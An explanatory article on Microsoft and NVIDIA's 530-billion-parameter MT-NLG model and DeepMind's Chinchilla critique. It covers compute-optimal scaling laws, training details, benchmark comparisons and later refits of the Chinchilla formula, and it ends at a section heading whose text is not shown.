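# Megatron-Turing NLG, the race to larger language models, and the Chinchilla critique

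## MT-NLG and the large language models it competed with

Megatron-Turing NLG (MT-NLG) is a language model with 530 billion parameters that Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA announced in October 2021. It had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, the OpenAI model that had started a race towards larger language models in May 2020. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued that MT-NLG and its rivals were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To support this argument, they presented Chinchilla, a much smaller model that performed better.

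Given the start of a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using numbers called parameters. Training runs text through the model in batches and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Researchers write N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens.

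Loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text, so lower is better. MT-NLG finished with a loss of 1.85. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, that corresponds to a geometric average probability of about 16% for the right token.

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and calculating the adjustments afterwards takes about twice as many operations. The total is about six operations per parameter per token, or C ≈ 6ND for N parameters and D tokens. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the parameters therefore has to halve the training text. Mixture-of-experts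 models use only some of their parameters on each token, so they can have enormous parameter counts with modest compute.

### The Kaplan rule

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which gave advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. They trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along smooth curves as they added parameters, text or compute. Researchers call a formula fitted to such a curve a scaling law. With ample text, doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%.

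Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size N for a compute budget C is proportional to C^0.73, and the best number of training tokens D is proportional to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 5.4 times larger but trained on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Kaplan and colleagues rounded these figures to 5 and 2, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that introduced Chinchilla, gave them as 5.5 and 1.8.

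The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice seems to conflict with another of the team's results, in which loss fell slightly faster with more data (exponent 0.095) than with more parameters (0.076). But the data exponent describes models limited by the supply of fresh text rather than by compute. For compute-limited training, the team fitted a formula with two terms, (Nc/N)^0.077 + (Sc/S)^0.76, where S is the number of times training updates the parameters and Nc and Sc are constants. The second term shrinks about as fast as S grows, while the first shrinks very slowly as N grows. Once the second is about a tenth of the first, more updates reduce the loss very little and extra compute is better used for a larger model. The team concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." On this account, the efficient run stops early, with the loss still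 about 10% above where it would eventually settle.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also showed that its rule for dividing compute between model size and training text must eventually fail. As compute grows, the rule adds text so slowly that it ends up predicting a lower loss than the paper's own data law allows for that much text. The paper put this point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and in 2020 described it as many orders of magnitude away. MT-NLG's training compute was 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND formula.

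### Four models in nineteen months

OpenAI acted on the rule first. Kaplan co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which says that OpenAI used his analysis to train much larger models on far fewer tokens than was typical. It describes GPT-3 as having 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier non-sparse language model.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs followed in August 2021 with Jurassic-1, which had 178 billion parameters. Lieber, Sharir and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Jurassic-1* that radical advances would need more than bigger networks, but added that "size does matter." VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that the model had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 and listed the Asian models that were still larger. The forum post *New GPT-3 competitor* expressed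 surprise that the margin was so small, since earlier trends had pointed to a successor at least ten times the size of GPT-3.

DeepMind's Gopher came out in December 2021 with 280 billion parameters. In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) made a more qualified case for size than their competitors did. They compared Gopher with smaller models of the same family and found large gains in reading comprehension and general knowledge, but much smaller ones in mathematics and logic.

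The parameter and token counts below come from the developers' own papers. The last two columns are calculations from them.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters, N | Tokens, D | Tokens per parameter | 6ND (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.20 × 10^23 |
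| MT-NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.59 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.04 × 10^23 |

Some of these figures are only roughly comparable. Jurassic-1's vocabulary includes whole phrases, so its tokens hold about 39% more text than GPT-3's. Hoffmann and colleagues, who counted operations in more detail, put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10^23 operations.

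The token column hardly changes. From GPT-3 to MT-NLG, compute rose by a factor of 2.7, and all of the increase went into parameters while the training text shrank by a tenth. Under the Kaplan rule, the same increase in compute would have meant about 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens. Microsoft and NVIDIA were still following the best published advice of the time, because MT-NLG's absolute parameter and token counts were near the rule's recommendation. Kaplan and colleagues' fitted constants, applied to MT-NLG's compute and the batch size they advised, give roughly 650 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens; for GPT-3's compute they give about 310 billion parameters. These are calculations that extrapolate the fit to models hundreds of times larger than any the team had trained. The 2024 analysis *Algorithmic progress in language models* also judged GPT-3's ratio of tokens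 to parameters close to what the rule recommends.

### Fitting 530 billion parameters onto GPUs

A model of this size does not fit on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does the training. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, budgeted 20 bytes of memory per parameter:

- 6 bytes for the parameter itself, in a 2-byte copy for fast arithmetic and a 4-byte copy for accuracy
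- 6 bytes for its gradient, the direction and size of the next adjustment, again in two copies
- 8 bytes for two running averages that the training algorithm, Adam, keeps for every parameter

Multiplied by 530 billion, that is 10.6 terabytes. The GPUs they used had 80 gigabytes each, so storage alone would fill 133 of them.

The engineers split the work in three ways. Within each server, they cut every layer into eight slices, one for each of the server's eight GPUs. The slices have to exchange results constantly, which is only practical over the fast links inside a single machine. Across servers, they divided the model's 105 layers into 35 stages of three layers each and passed results from one server to the next, which needs far less communication. One complete copy of the model therefore took 280 GPUs (8 × 35). They then ran many copies side by side, gave each a share of every batch, and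 combined the adjustments from all the copies.

An assembly line like this wastes time while it fills and empties. If a copy of the model processes m pieces of a batch through p stages, it is busy for m/(m + p − 1) of the time. 280 servers hold eight copies, so each copy gets 240 of the 1,920 text sequences in a batch and, if it processes them one at a time, is busy 88% of the time. On 420 servers, twelve copies get 160 sequences each and are busy 82% of the time. This accounts for part of the slowdown that Smith and colleagues measured, from 126 trillion operations per second per GPU on 280 servers to 113 trillion on 420. Each GPU's theoretical peak is 312 trillion.

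Microsoft and NVIDIA did not publish the length of the training run, but their speed measurements allow an estimate. Each batch held 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 3.9 million tokens, so 270 billion tokens make about 68,700 batches. The run would take 48 days on 280 servers, at 60.1 seconds per batch, or 35 days on 420 servers, at 44.4 seconds. These estimates are rough because they leave out restarts and the smaller batches at the start of training. The GPUs also did about a third more arithmetic than 6ND, because they recomputed intermediate results to save memory, and outside estimates of MT-NLG's compute depend on whether they count this recomputation.

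### The text

The training corpus held 339 billion tokens in 15 datasets. Eleven came from the Pile, a public collection that includes books, Wikipedia, scientific abstracts and code. The team added two snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, a set of news articles and a set of stories. They kept about a fifth of the extracted web text after filtering it for quality, and removed near-duplicates and passages that overlapped with their planned tests.

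The team trained MT-NLG on 270 billion tokens, sampling more heavily from the datasets it rated highest. Training covered OpenWebText2, a set of web pages, 3.6 times and Wikipedia 3.2 times, but only half of each Common Crawl snapshot and a fifth of the code. The published sampling rates imply about 200 billion distinct tokens, which means that about 140 billion tokens the team had collected and cleaned went unused. Training also stopped short of the 340 billion tokens over which the team had planned to lower the learning rate. Rae and colleagues left an even larger share of their text unused when they trained Gopher, using 12.8% of a corpus of about 2.35 trillion tokens.

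### What three times the parameters bought

Smith and colleagues tested MT-NLG zero-shot, with no worked examples in the prompt, and few-shot, with several. The table below compares MT-NLG with GPT-3 on six of their tests. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the last word of a passage; BoolQ has yes/no questions about a paragraph; Winogrande, HellaSwag and PIQA test common sense; and RACE-h has reading questions from school English exams. The scores are the percentages of correct answers that Smith and colleagues published.

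| Test | GPT-3 zero-shot | MT-NLG zero-shot | Gain | Gopher | GPT-3 few-shot | MT-NLG few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 76.6 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| BoolQ | 60.5 | 78.2 | 17.7 | – | 77.5 | 84.8 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 73.0 | 2.8 | 70.2 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 80.2 | 1.3 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| PIQA | 81.0 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.2 |
| RACE-h | 45.5 | 47.9 | 2.4 | 71.6 (few-shot) | 46.8 | 47.9 |

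MT-NLG beat GPT-3 in every comparison, but five of its six zero-shot gains were under three points, even though it had three times the parameters and used 2.7 times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law predicts modest gains, since tripling the parameter count should cut the loss by only about 8%.

Gains of this size are hard to distinguish from the effects of how the tester presents the question. Lieber and colleagues gave Jurassic-1 the same science questions in six layouts that differed slightly in capitalization and line breaks, and its accuracy on the harder set ranged from 47.5% to 49.7%. MT-NLG's own zero-shot score on HANS, a test of grammatical inference, was 60.7% in the October announcement and 51.6% in the paper a few months later.

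MT-NLG's one large gain over GPT-3, on BoolQ, probably owes a lot to prompt format. Lieber and colleagues ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's commercial interface with their own prompts and got 75.9% zero-shot, compared with the 60.5% in the table. Against their score, MT-NLG's lead shrinks from 17.7 points to 2.3. The few-shot lead of seven points is better evidence of a real improvement, since worked examples show both models the format.

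On RACE-h, MT-NLG scored 47.9%, well below the 71.6% scored by Gopher, which had about half as many parameters. Smith and colleagues noted that DeepMind had used a different prompt format, which may explain some of the gap, though 24 points seems large for format alone to explain. Rae and colleagues credited the combination of scale and data, because their 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the same text, scored only 30.6%. MT-NLG beat Gopher on the three common-sense tests, by 2.8, 1.0 and 0.2 points.

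### "Learn even faster"

Microsoft's October announcement, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, presented the short training run as a strength. The companies wrote that MT-NLG had been trained on fewer tokens than earlier models, "showing the ability of larger models to learn even faster."

MT-NLG may have learned more per token than GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues had found that larger models reach a given loss on less text, and MT-NLG's scores are consistent with that. But MT-NLG trained on only 10% fewer tokens than GPT-3, and each token took three times as much compute to process. Its training therefore used 2.7 times as much compute, which is what developers pay for. The two teams also trained on different text, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of data.

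The MT-NLG paper contains evidence that more text was still helping, and nothing in either document suggests that 270 billion tokens was enough. Smith and colleagues ran HANS on versions of the model saved at different points in training and found that the number of tokens seen clearly affected the score. They attributed good performance to the amount of training as well as model size.

### "Largest"

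The announcement's headline called MT-NLG the world's largest generative language model, but the text narrowed this to the largest "monolithic" one, meaning dense. The qualification matters because Smith and colleagues acknowledged mixture-of-experts models with 1.6, 1.75 and 10 trillion parameters. The claim to have tripled the previous record was a little generous. It holds against GPT-3, but VentureBeat ranked the Chinese model PanGu-Alpha, which Smith and colleagues class as dense, above Jurassic-1's 178 billion parameters.

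MT-NLG was the largest dense model trained in full, but NVIDIA had already run one nearly twice as large. In April 2021, *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) reported training steps on a model with one trillion parameters, at 502 petaFLOP/s across 3,072 GPUs. According to NVIDIA's accompanying post, *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron*, the team ran only a few hundred steps to measure speed and never trained the model to completion. At 6.3 million tokens per step, that is perhaps two billion tokens. NVIDIA assumed that a full run would take 450 billion tokens and last 84 days.

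The same speed test included a 530-billion-parameter model with 105 layers, the same layer width as MT-NLG and the same 280 GPUs per copy. NVIDIA had therefore tested MT-NLG's exact shape half a year before the announcement, which suggests that hardware efficiency influenced the choice of 530 billion parameters at least as much as any estimate of the best size for the compute. For the trillion-parameter model, NVIDIA assumed 0.45 tokens per parameter, close to MT-NLG's eventual 0.5.

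The developers' reports are good evidence of what they built and how it scored, but not of whether the compute was well spent, because none of the teams varied the amount of training text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, each on 300 billion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher in six sizes, also on 300 billion tokens each. Microsoft and NVIDIA published results for a single model. Finding out whether a smaller model trained on more text would have beaten MT-NLG required holding compute fixed while varying both model size and the amount of text.

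## DeepMind's experiments and what they imply for MT-NLG

Hoffmann and colleagues asked which combination of parameters N and training tokens D gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute C. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also fixes D, so each compute budget has one best model size. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and analyzed the results in three ways.

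### Three ways to find the best size

The first method uses training curves. The team trained each model size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and plotted how the loss fell as each run used more compute. Small models have the lowest loss at first, and larger ones overtake them as compute increases. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, the team found the run with the lowest loss and noted its N and D. They then fitted power laws, which made the best N and the best D both proportional to C^0.50.

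For the second method, the team fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, each for just long enough to use up the budget. The final losses form a valley when plotted against model size, because the models on the left are too small and those on the right have seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each valley, and the lowest points gave N proportional to C^0.49. The valleys are slightly lopsided, but Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found that this shifts the estimated optimum by only about 4% in a noise-free simulation of DeepMind's loss formula.

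That formula is the third method. The team fitted it to the final losses of the runs from the first two:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

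Substituting D = C/(6N) into the loss and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the best split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this point, 1% more parameters would reduce the loss as much as 1% more text. Anywhere else, a developer could lower the loss by moving compute from one to the other. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and DeepMind estimated this exponent at 0.46.

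The table shows the three results next to Kaplan's, with the best model for the compute DeepMind had spent on Gopher. The token count for the third method was calculated from its model size.

| Method | Exponent for N | Exponent for D | Best N for Gopher's compute | Best D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion |
| 2. Equal-compute valleys | 0.49 | 0.51 | 63 billion | 1.4 trillion |
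| 3. Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | – | – |

The three methods share many training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate experiments would be. But Hoffmann and colleagues also repeated the second method on web pages and on computer code, and got exponents for N of 0.50 and 0.53. They also tested the two rules directly at 10^21 FLOP. Kaplan's rule gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters at that budget, and DeepMind's gives 2.86 billion. They trained one model of about each size, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

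### Twenty tokens per parameter

If N and D both grow as C^0.50, their ratio stays constant. According to the curves fitted by the first method, a model with 1 billion parameters is the best choice at 1.21 × 10^20 FLOP, which is enough compute to train it on C/(6N) = 20.2 billion tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters needs 205 billion tokens, and one with a trillion needs 21.2 trillion. The rule of about 20 tokens per parameter comes from these estimates. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so the best model size is roughly the square root of C/120.

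Under Kaplan's exponents, the ratio of training tokens to parameters falls with compute C as C^−0.46, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts it to about a third. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and MT-NLG had 0.5.

The published formula doesn't fit the rule, since its optimum for Gopher's compute has about 60 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) traced the mismatch to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early, and got about 20 after refitting the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) also found about 20 with each of three ways of counting the models' parameters.

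### The learning-rate explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their result and that of Kaplan's team partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each batch changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it along a cosine curve, so that the model improves quickly early on and settles at the end. Kaplan and colleagues had planned this curve for about 130 billion tokens in every run, and read off losses partway through. At 10 billion tokens on such a schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is higher than if the developers had planned for 10 billion from the start. This made short runs look worse than they should have, which, according to DeepMind, contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

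DeepMind showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the best split between model size and data. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), by reproducing Kaplan's setup and correcting it step by step. The exponents below are for one of their two datasets, and the other gave similar values.

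| Correction | Exponent for N |
|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's setup) | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The starting value is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before adjusting for batch size. The first two corrections account for most of the change. The last layer is a large part of a small model, so leaving it out had distorted the comparison between sizes. The warm-up had been so long that the smallest models reached their best stopping point before it ended. DeepMind's own explanation, learning-rate decay, accounts for a change of only 0.03, and the exponent in the last row matches DeepMind's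 without any decay.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) also traced most of the gap to how Kaplan's team counted parameters in small models. In Pearce and Song's experiments on models with under 5 million parameters, switching to DeepMind's schedule raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, when it should have fallen if DeepMind's explanation were correct. DeepMind was therefore probably right about the exponent but mostly wrong about why Kaplan's differed.

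A learning-rate schedule that doesn't match the length of training can still waste part of the run. MT-NLG's schedule was 26% too long because Smith and colleagues planned to train on 340 billion tokens but stopped at 270 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues tried schedules that were between 10% and 400% too long and found clear losses in performance beyond 25%, so MT-NLG was right at that threshold. The cosine formula puts its final learning rate at about 19% of the peak instead of the planned 10%. This mismatch probably hurt performance much less than the shortage of text did.

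### The best model for MT-NLG's compute

MT-NLG used about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 1.5 times DeepMind's figure for Gopher. By the first method, the best model size for Gopher's compute was 67 billion parameters. Multiplying by the square root of 1.5 gives about 82 billion for MT-NLG, which leaves enough compute for 1.75 trillion tokens. MT-NLG had 6.5 times as many parameters as this and was trained on 6.5 times less text. The third method gives an even smaller model, with about 48 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens.

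These figures are extrapolations, since MT-NLG's compute was nearly 300 times the largest budget in the second method. DeepMind's interval for that method's exponent is 0.46 to 0.53. Over a 300-fold increase in compute, the two ends of the interval differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the recommended model size, which is far too little to justify 530 billion parameters.

The calculation can also start from model size. By the first method, a model with 520 billion parameters is the best choice only for a developer with 3.43 × 10^25 FLOP of compute and 11 trillion training tokens. Both figures are about 40 times what MT-NLG had, or about 160 times by the published formula.

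Microsoft and NVIDIA couldn't have trained the 82-billion-parameter model on their 339-billion-token corpus without repeating it about five times. DeepMind's corpus was large enough.

The formula can also estimate how much the poor split raised the loss. The table gives estimates, based on the published constants, for the three real models and the 82-billion-parameter alternative. The totals include E = 1.69, and small differences are due to rounding.

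| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term, A/N^α | Data term, B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| Best for MT-NLG's compute (method 1) | 82 billion | 1.75 trillion | 0.079 | 0.153 | 1.922 |

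In MT-NLG's predicted loss, the data term is six times the size term. Adding 1% more text would have lowered the predicted loss about five times as much as adding 1% more parameters, with the same increase in compute. MT-NLG and Gopher have almost the same predicted loss, although MT-NLG used 70% more compute by the 6ND formula. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.054 lower than MT-NLG's, so it would give the right token about 5.5% more probability on average.

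With the unrounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the paper's source files, even a model with infinitely many parameters would only match Chinchilla's loss of 1.921 after training on 270 billion tokens. With the rounded constants behind the table, its loss would be 1.949, which is worse than Chinchilla's.

The predictions are for models trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so they don't forecast MT-NLG's loss on its own data. MT-NLG's actual final loss of 1.85 is lower than any figure in the table, but it comes from different text. Loss is averaged per token, so it also changes when a tokenizer cuts the same text into more or fewer tokens. The formula is useful here for comparing ways to allocate compute within one setup.

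### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind then tested the prediction at full scale. The three methods had put the best model size for Gopher's compute at 40 to 70 billion parameters. DeepMind chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla clearly beat Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6% correctly, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. On 62 language and reasoning tasks from BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%, and did worse on four. It also predicted text better on all 19 parts of the Pile that DeepMind tested. DeepMind gave this result less weight because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text, so its training data was more likely to include some of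 the test passages.

The comparison is close to a controlled experiment, but not quite. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the two models' compute as equal, while the 6ND formula gives Chinchilla 17% more. By the published formula, this is worth less than 0.01 of the predicted 0.057 difference in loss. The team also changed several other things:

- They replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay (a pull of the parameters towards zero) differently.
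- They kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training.
- They modified the tokenizer slightly, though 94% of its tokens stayed the same.
- They changed the data mix, with books rising from 27% to 30% and web pages falling from 48% to 45%.

Appendix G of the paper covers the first two changes. In a 680-million-parameter model, Chinchilla's optimizer and precision settings together clearly beat Gopher's. AdamW also beat Adam in models with 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Some of Chinchilla's advantage therefore came from better training technique, but the appendix doesn't estimate how much, and it doesn't test the tokenizer or data mix. The case for the 20-to-1 rule doesn't depend on these differences, because the smaller runs compared sizes within one setup. But the 7.6-point gain on MMLU reflects all the changes combined, not just the better split.

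### Chinchilla against MT-NLG

There is much less evidence against MT-NLG itself. DeepMind didn't train or run MT-NLG. It compared Chinchilla with the scores that Microsoft and NVIDIA had published. There are five usable tests, all zero-shot. Gopher's scores are included for comparison.

| Test | Chinchilla | MT-NLG | Lead over MT-NLG | Gopher | Lead over Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 77.4 | 76.6 | 0.8 | 74.5 | 2.9 |
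| HellaSwag | 80.8 | 80.2 | 0.6 | 79.2 | 1.6 |
| PIQA | 81.8 | 82.0 | −0.2 | 81.8 | 0.0 |
| Winogrande | 74.9 | 73.0 | 1.9 | 70.1 | 4.8 |
| BoolQ | 83.7 | 78.2 | 5.5 | 79.3 | 4.4 |

On a sixth test, RACE-h, Chinchilla scored 82.3% and MT-NLG scored 47.9%, but Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the two scores aren't comparable because the prompt formats differed.

The paper's abstract claims that Chinchilla "uniformly and significantly outperforms" Gopher, GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and MT-NLG, and Hoffmann and colleagues kept the phrase in the version published at NeurIPS. "Uniformly" is wrong for MT-NLG, which beat Chinchilla on PIQA, as the body of the paper reports. It also isn't strictly true of Gopher, which tied Chinchilla on PIQA and beat it on a few MMLU subjects and BIG-bench tasks, or of Jurassic-1, which was better at predicting two parts of the Pile.

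"Significantly" is fair for Gopher but hard to defend for MT-NLG. Four of the five differences are under two points, and changes in prompt layout alone had changed Jurassic-1's accuracy by about that much. The fifth is on BoolQ, where scores are especially sensitive to format. MT-NLG's score rose from 78.2% to 82.5% when Smith and colleagues added a single worked example to the prompt, which closes most of the gap.

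These five tests may also understate Chinchilla's advantage. Its average lead on them is 1.7 points over MT-NLG and 2.7 over Gopher, but it leads Gopher by 7.6 points on MMLU and 10.7 on BIG-bench. DeepMind had no MT-NLG scores for either benchmark. Since MT-NLG and Gopher have nearly the same predicted loss, Chinchilla would probably have beaten MT-NLG by a wide margin on MMLU too.

The comparison does show that Chinchilla roughly matched or slightly beat MT-NLG with about a third less training compute and less than a seventh of the parameters. Because MT-NLG is larger, it also needs about 7.6 times as much compute to generate each token.

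### Two large runs

The main limitation Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge is that they had only two comparable large-scale runs, Gopher and Chinchilla, with none at intermediate scales. They trained Chinchilla only once because of the cost. Two runs are enough to show that one split between model size and training data is better than another, but not to locate the optimum. A model with 40 billion parameters, as the third method recommended, or one with 100 billion might have done better still.

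The team also assumed that the best model size follows a power law at every scale, though their own data curve slightly at high compute. Fits to the larger runs give smaller optimal models than fits to the smaller runs, so the 82 billion parameters estimated for MT-NLG's compute may be too many. The runs behind the scaling laws used less than one full pass through the training corpus, so they don't show how much a developer short of text, as Microsoft and NVIDIA were, would gain by training on the same text several times.

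## How the Chinchilla result has held up

DeepMind had only two comparable large runs, but Google added another in April 2022, about a week after the Chinchilla paper. Google's PaLM model had 540 billion parameters, almost the same as MT-NLG, but was trained on 780 billion tokens, compared with MT-NLG's 270 billion. Training took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.9 times MT-NLG's compute. The table compares the two models' zero-shot scores. PaLM's scores are from *PaLM* by Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues (2022).

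| Test | MT-NLG | PaLM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 76.6 | 77.9 | 1.3 |
| BoolQ | 78.2 | 88.0 | 9.8 |
| Winogrande | 73.0 | 81.1 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag | 80.2 | 83.4 | 3.2 |
| PIQA | 82.0 | 82.3 | 0.3 |
| RACE-h | 47.9 | 49.1 | 1.2 |

Microsoft and NVIDIA trained MT-NLG with 2.7 times GPT-3's compute, and all of the increase went to more parameters. Google trained PaLM with 2.9 times MT-NLG's compute and used nearly all of the increase to train on more text. Excluding BoolQ, where performance depends heavily on prompt format, the average zero-shot gain was 1.6 points from GPT-3 to MT-NLG and 2.8 points from MT-NLG to PaLM.

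That fits DeepMind's argument, but Google changed much more than the amount of text. About half of PaLM's training data was social media conversation, and the rest included many languages and more code. Google also used a much larger vocabulary, a different optimizer and a modified layer design. The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the extra tokens.

PaLM also beat Chinchilla on all five tests that DeepMind had used to compare Chinchilla with MT-NLG, and scored 69.3% on MMLU to Chinchilla's 67.6%. However, it used 4.3 times as much compute as Chinchilla. Chowdhery and colleagues acknowledged that they had mainly studied model size, and left open how a 62-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion tokens, using about the same compute, would compare with PaLM.

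### Could a bigger model have caught up?

In the July 2022 post *chinchilla's wild implications*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist went further, arguing from DeepMind's loss formula that no model trained on only 300 billion tokens could match Chinchilla, whatever its size. The published constants give a data term of 0.251 for that many tokens, so even a model with infinitely many parameters would have a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, slightly above Chinchilla's 1.937.

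The argument depends on a difference of 0.004, and DeepMind's constants were not accurate enough to support it. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 of DeepMind's runs from a published chart by reading each run's loss from the color of its dot. DeepMind had averaged the fitting errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too soon. As a result, the confidence interval for the model-size exponent was 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. Rounding added to the error, because shortening the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

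Their corrected formula is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies it to the same models, with PaLM added.

| Model | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-NLG | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| PaLM | 0.040 | 0.093 | 1.950 |
| Best for MT-NLG's compute (89 billion parameters, 1.6 trillion tokens) | 0.075 | 0.071 | 1.964 |

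MT-NLG still ranks below Chinchilla, but the gap shrinks from 0.054 to 0.021. The claim about "any size" fails. With 270 billion tokens, an infinitely large model would reach 1.8172 + 0.1373 = 1.9545. That is 0.0194 below Chinchilla's 1.9739, so a finite model can catch up once its size term falls to 0.0194:

N = (482.01/0.0194)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 4.3 trillion parameters

Training it would take about 12 times Chinchilla's compute. With nostalgebraist's 300 billion tokens, the break-even size is about 2.2 trillion parameters, and training would take nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. Both sizes are rough, since small changes in the constants change them a lot. The practical advice still holds in a weaker form, because adding parameters could have worked but would have taken an impractical amount of compute.

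Under the corrected formula, a developer could have reached MT-NLG's predicted loss with about a third of its compute by using the best split between model size and data, 51 billion parameters and 950 billion tokens.

Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula didn't fit them. These runs had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, which makes them the closest to MT-NLG in that ratio, and some of their losses were up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. The reason is unclear. Taken at face value, these runs suggest that extreme undertraining is even worse than the formula predicts.

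Yet a fit that includes them puts MT-NLG's predicted loss within about 0.003 of Chinchilla's, because in that fit the benefit of more text shrinks faster. The fit is uncertain, since the standard error of its data constant is about five times the constant. Even if the losses were equal, MT-NLG would have used 46% more compute than Chinchilla.

### Why Kaplan's rule favored size

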